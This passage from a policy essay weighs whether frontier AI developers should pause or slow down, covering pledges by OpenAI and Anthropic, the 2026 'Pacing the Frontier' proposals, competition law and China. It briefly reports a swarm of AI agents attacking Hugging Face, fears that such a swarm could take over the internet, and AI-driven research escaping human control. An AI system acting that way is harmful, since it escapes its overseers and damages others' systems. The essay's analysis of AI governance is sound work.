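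| Assumption | Race on and save the lead | Stop for good | Limited pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.0 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Alignment is hard, so Plan C reduces the risk only to 45% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The developer has a one-in-ten chance of spending its lead on safety | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Stopping and pausing are five times as persuasive | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| All the risks are a hundred times smaller | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

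Alexander's conclusion holds in the first row, where alignment is manageable, the developer has a fair chance of keeping its word, and rivals are hard to influence. If any one of those assumptions changes, stopping permanently is better than racing on. In the last row, closer to the sceptics' view, none of the three courses does much for safety, and the ordinary drawbacks of delay matter more.

The limited pause does well partly because, in the example, it is two-thirds as persuasive as a permanent stop. That figure may be too high, because a rival that knows the pause will end if nobody follows can keep working until it does. If alignment is hard and the limited pause raises the chance of a global pause by only half a percentage point, it lowers the risk by 0.7 points, barely more than racing on would and much less than a permanent stop would.

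The example also leaves out how the developer's racing affects its rivals' speed. In the first row, continuing to race is 3.8 points better than stopping permanently. If the developer's participation adds more risk than that by making rivals hurry or cut their tests, the developer should stop, even under Alexander's assumptions about alignment and its own good faith.

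## Restraint on condition that rivals join

Irving's limited pause begins with one developer and ends if nobody follows. Most leading developers instead say they would slow down once their rivals agreed to do the same. Hobbes's second law of nature, in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, similarly requires a person to be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his right to everything. But his first law requires everyone to seek peace for as long as there is hope of getting it. So although Hobbes excused people from following rules that nobody else followed, he didn't let them simply wait for others.

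### Two early promises

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values, and came close to building AGI "before we do". OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Keeping this promise would be an enormous sacrifice, because OpenAI would have to leave the race. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, how careful the rival is and how close it is to AGI. The words "before we do" also weaken the promise, because neither company has to stop if the two are level. OpenAI said it was worried about a late race with no time for precautions, but the promise is least likely to apply when the race is closest. In 2026 OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, even when Anthropic was ahead.

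In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), under the third version, from February 2026, this promise no longer holds if Anthropic believes it lacks a significant lead.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors went ahead. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates the precautions it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it promises regular public reports on risk. Chris Painter of METR warned in the same Time article that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow in small steps, none of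 which sets off an alarm. The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because the promise required little of Anthropic while its models were weak, and the company dropped it as they were becoming dangerous.

Kaplan's argument is strong against long pauses by a single developer but weak against repairing faults in the developer's own models. The new condition also shares a weakness with OpenAI's, because it no longer requires restraint when the race is close. But Anthropic has since done more than the policy requires. It delayed pretraining in a month when all three leaders released flagship models, and it could hardly have been sure of a significant lead.

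### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company called for slower development and raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Tech Trenches dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

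On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Zvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI research done by AI could soon accelerate beyond anyone's control, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

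Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count that Zvi reprints, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Employees who didn't sign may still have agreed, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Zvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing, which matters if the other developers will hold back only when every rival joins.

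On 11 September Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
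2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and he considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. He saw the matter as urgent because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models,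 so another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman agreed that day and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto reports that Hassabis was also supportive. Zuckerberg was less convinced and pointed to Meta's own delay.

The supporters did not all agree to the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, about what models do inside the companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

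In his November essay, Amodei called for a law covering risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of the frontier. According to UA.News, developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before selling it. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

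The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before any developer uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough measure of how much it will hold back if its rivals don't.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is nearly speechless at how inadequate this is. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. If six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, as he assumes, six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between a year and a year and a half, close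 to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The time gained would be less in both cases, because work with the previous model continues during each wait.

### What a developer owes while it waits

A developer can reasonably make restraint conditional on its rivals joining only if that restraint achieves little alone, such as a long delay in releasing a model that rivals will soon match. It must still meet its basic safety duties before they join, because those protect others even when only one developer meets them. For example, a monitor on a test machine protects Hugging Face whether or not Google installs one too.

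The developer must also try to bring the agreement about. Under contract law, a buyer who agrees to pay for a house once an inspector approves it can't lock the inspector out and then refuse to pay because the approval never came. Similarly, a developer that lobbies against a common rule, or insists on terms it knows no rival will accept, can't cite the lack of an agreement as its reason for racing.

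Anthropic's conduct on this point is mixed. Its leaked draft of a federal law would have overridden many state laws. But in November, in passages Zvi quotes with approval, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be primarily a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm.

Rivals and governments also need to know what the developer would do if the condition were met. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei thinks so, others can try to arrange one. If he doesn't, he is offering only a joint slowdown, and nobody planning a global pause should count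 on Anthropic's support.

Openness to checks matters because a developer can gain by breaking a joint promise. In the earlier game with two developers, when *q* is 0.7, each expects 47.5 if both are careful. One that secretly drops its precautions expects 56. Suppose evaluators catch it with probability *d*, and the rival then becomes careless too, which leaves each with 40. Cheating is worth

56 × (1 − *d*) + 40 × *d* = 56 − 16*d*

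which is less than 47.5 if *d* is above about 0.53. The evaluators don't have to be infallible. If they catch cheating somewhat more than half the time, and early enough for the rival to react, a self-interested developer that expects its rival to keep the bargain will keep it too. The companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, which could easily push *d* below that level.

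The more rivals a developer requires to join before it slows down, the less likely they are all to agree. If it waits for three rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all three will agree about 51% of the time. If it waits for six, the figure is 26%. A developer that wants the agreement to happen should therefore require only the rivals that could overtake it during the slowdown to join. In a two-month slowdown, it doesn't need to wait for a company that is a year behind.

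Finally, the developer should hold back first where it would give up little by doing so. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Within two months the Americans, the British and the Soviets had signed a treaty against such tests. Kennedy gave up fairly little, since the United States could still test underground and other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere. The example is only partly encouraging, because an earlier moratorium had collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A training run is also much harder for outsiders to detect than an atmospheric test.

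Anthropic was the first to agree to admit evaluators, and OpenAI made the same promise that day. A developer could start a slowdown the same way, by waiting two weeks and continuing to wait only if its closest rivals joined. If it started with a seven-week lead and they refused, it would still be five weeks ahead.

### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Trailing companies suspect that a joint slowdown would mostly benefit the leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says that a blanket slowdown arranged in private would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects smaller rivals that can't compete on quality to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Karpf (2026),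 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is currently winning it.

Amodei gives these critics some support. He lists, as one attraction of coordinated pacing, that developers could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Leaders can accept a slowdown more easily if they keep their advantage, but their smaller competitors fear exactly that.

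Whether the charge is right depends on who has to slow down. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone stops for two months, it will still be six months behind. If the agreement covers only models more capable than today's best, the institute can keep working during the pause and reduce the gap to four months. This narrower agreement also focuses on the models whose dangers people understand least.

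A limit of this kind would not remove the whole problem, because a smaller developer that reached it would need evaluators, secure buildings and good filters, which would take up a far larger share of Cohere's budget than of Google's. The distinction is still a fair test of a leader's motives. Frosst's objection loses most of its force if Anthropic would accept an agreement that let others catch up to its present level, but he is right to distrust Anthropic if it would accept only one that kept them where they are.

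### Whether competition law allows an agreement

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers of all four in a federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay and the replies to it, and that subscribers will get less for their money. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that none of the companies had responded by the day after the filing.

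The plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down on its own, but say that rivals may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

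The public evidence that the companies made a deal looks weak. American competition law forbids agreements between rivals, but companies may reach similar decisions separately. The replies to Amodei also differed considerably, and Musk expected research to continue at the same speed.

If the companies did make an agreement, however, it might be illegal even if they meant well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that a defendant can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, since Congress has already decided in favour of competition. This is awkward for developers, because the more precisely one of them states what it would do if its rivals did the same, the more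 its statement resembles an offer to make an agreement.

Amodei wants a narrow waiver, for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers needn't wait for an exemption before they start building confidence in their safety. Both may be right, because they could be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably admit the same evaluators or share testing methods under present law, but an agreement to release models more slowly carries a much greater legal risk. The Mercatus Center, an American research institute, wants the authorities to presume that joint AI projects are good for competition if they are reasonably limited to research, testing and validation. That would remove some uncertainty, but it wouldn't cover a promise to slow down.

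Developers have already cooperated to protect their own interests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have been sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. Competition law is therefore a poor reason for refusing all cooperation on safety. A developer that fears an agreement on pace would break the law should ask the government for permission, as Amodei has done.

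### Whether China would benefit

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks the danger is imaginary and America would lose its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and WKAR quotes him as saying "the only one that is happy about it is China".

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, compared the proposal to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The criticism had some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and stop Chinese developers from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government has less reason to join a slowdown that it sees as part of a plan to keep it behind.

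Amodei answers the China objection by saying that any agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be a decisive military threat. The second option leaves more room to slow down if the American lead is larger. Anthropic says GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at exploiting software flaws about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. If that gap is typical and Chinese developers keep up their pace, American developers could together delay their work by six weeks and lose less than a fifth of their lead. If they worked at half speed, they would lose all of it in 16 months. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against a long American slowdown than against a short one. It would also be weaker if Chinese developers depended heavily on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

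An agreement that included China would avoid the problem if each side could check on the other. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants both countries to stop training and releasing new models until they can keep the best ones under control. IFP, a Washington research group, recommends that the two governments move more gradually, using their AI dialogue to write guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The White House has already agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but this falls far short of letting each side inspect the other's data centres.

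Trump's objection and Frosst's are hard to satisfy together. An agreement that binds only the leading American companies gives developers in Canada and China a chance to catch up, while one that binds everyone lets the leaders keep their advantage. A limit on the most capable models is probably the best compromise, because smaller companies can keep improving until they reach it, and the United States can decide how long it lasts based on how far behind China is.

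### Whether the promise is a pose

Sacks's remark that developers can slow down without anyone's approval suggests a simpler explanation for all these conditions, which is that a company can appear responsible without giving up anything by saying it would stop if others did. Even the plaintiffs in California, who want the companies held to competition law, agree that each company is free to slow down on its own.

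But a lone developer lacks more than permission. It can sincerely want a long joint slowdown and believe that a long slowdown on its own would do little good with a rival close behind. Sacks is right about restraint that works without rivals joining, such as repairing a known fault, and a developer that postpones this until its rivals agree deserves his suspicion.

The cases in between are harder to judge. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay to pretraining don't depend on rivals, so the company is now acting as well as making promises. It still decides for itself when to resume, but more precise terms would remove some of the doubt this creates. Anthropic could announce, with the government's permission if needed, that it will wait 60 days with each new model as soon as OpenAI and Google let evaluators confirm that they are doing the same. If both accepted and Anthropic then found a new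 reason to hurry, everyone would know that it hadn't meant what it promised.
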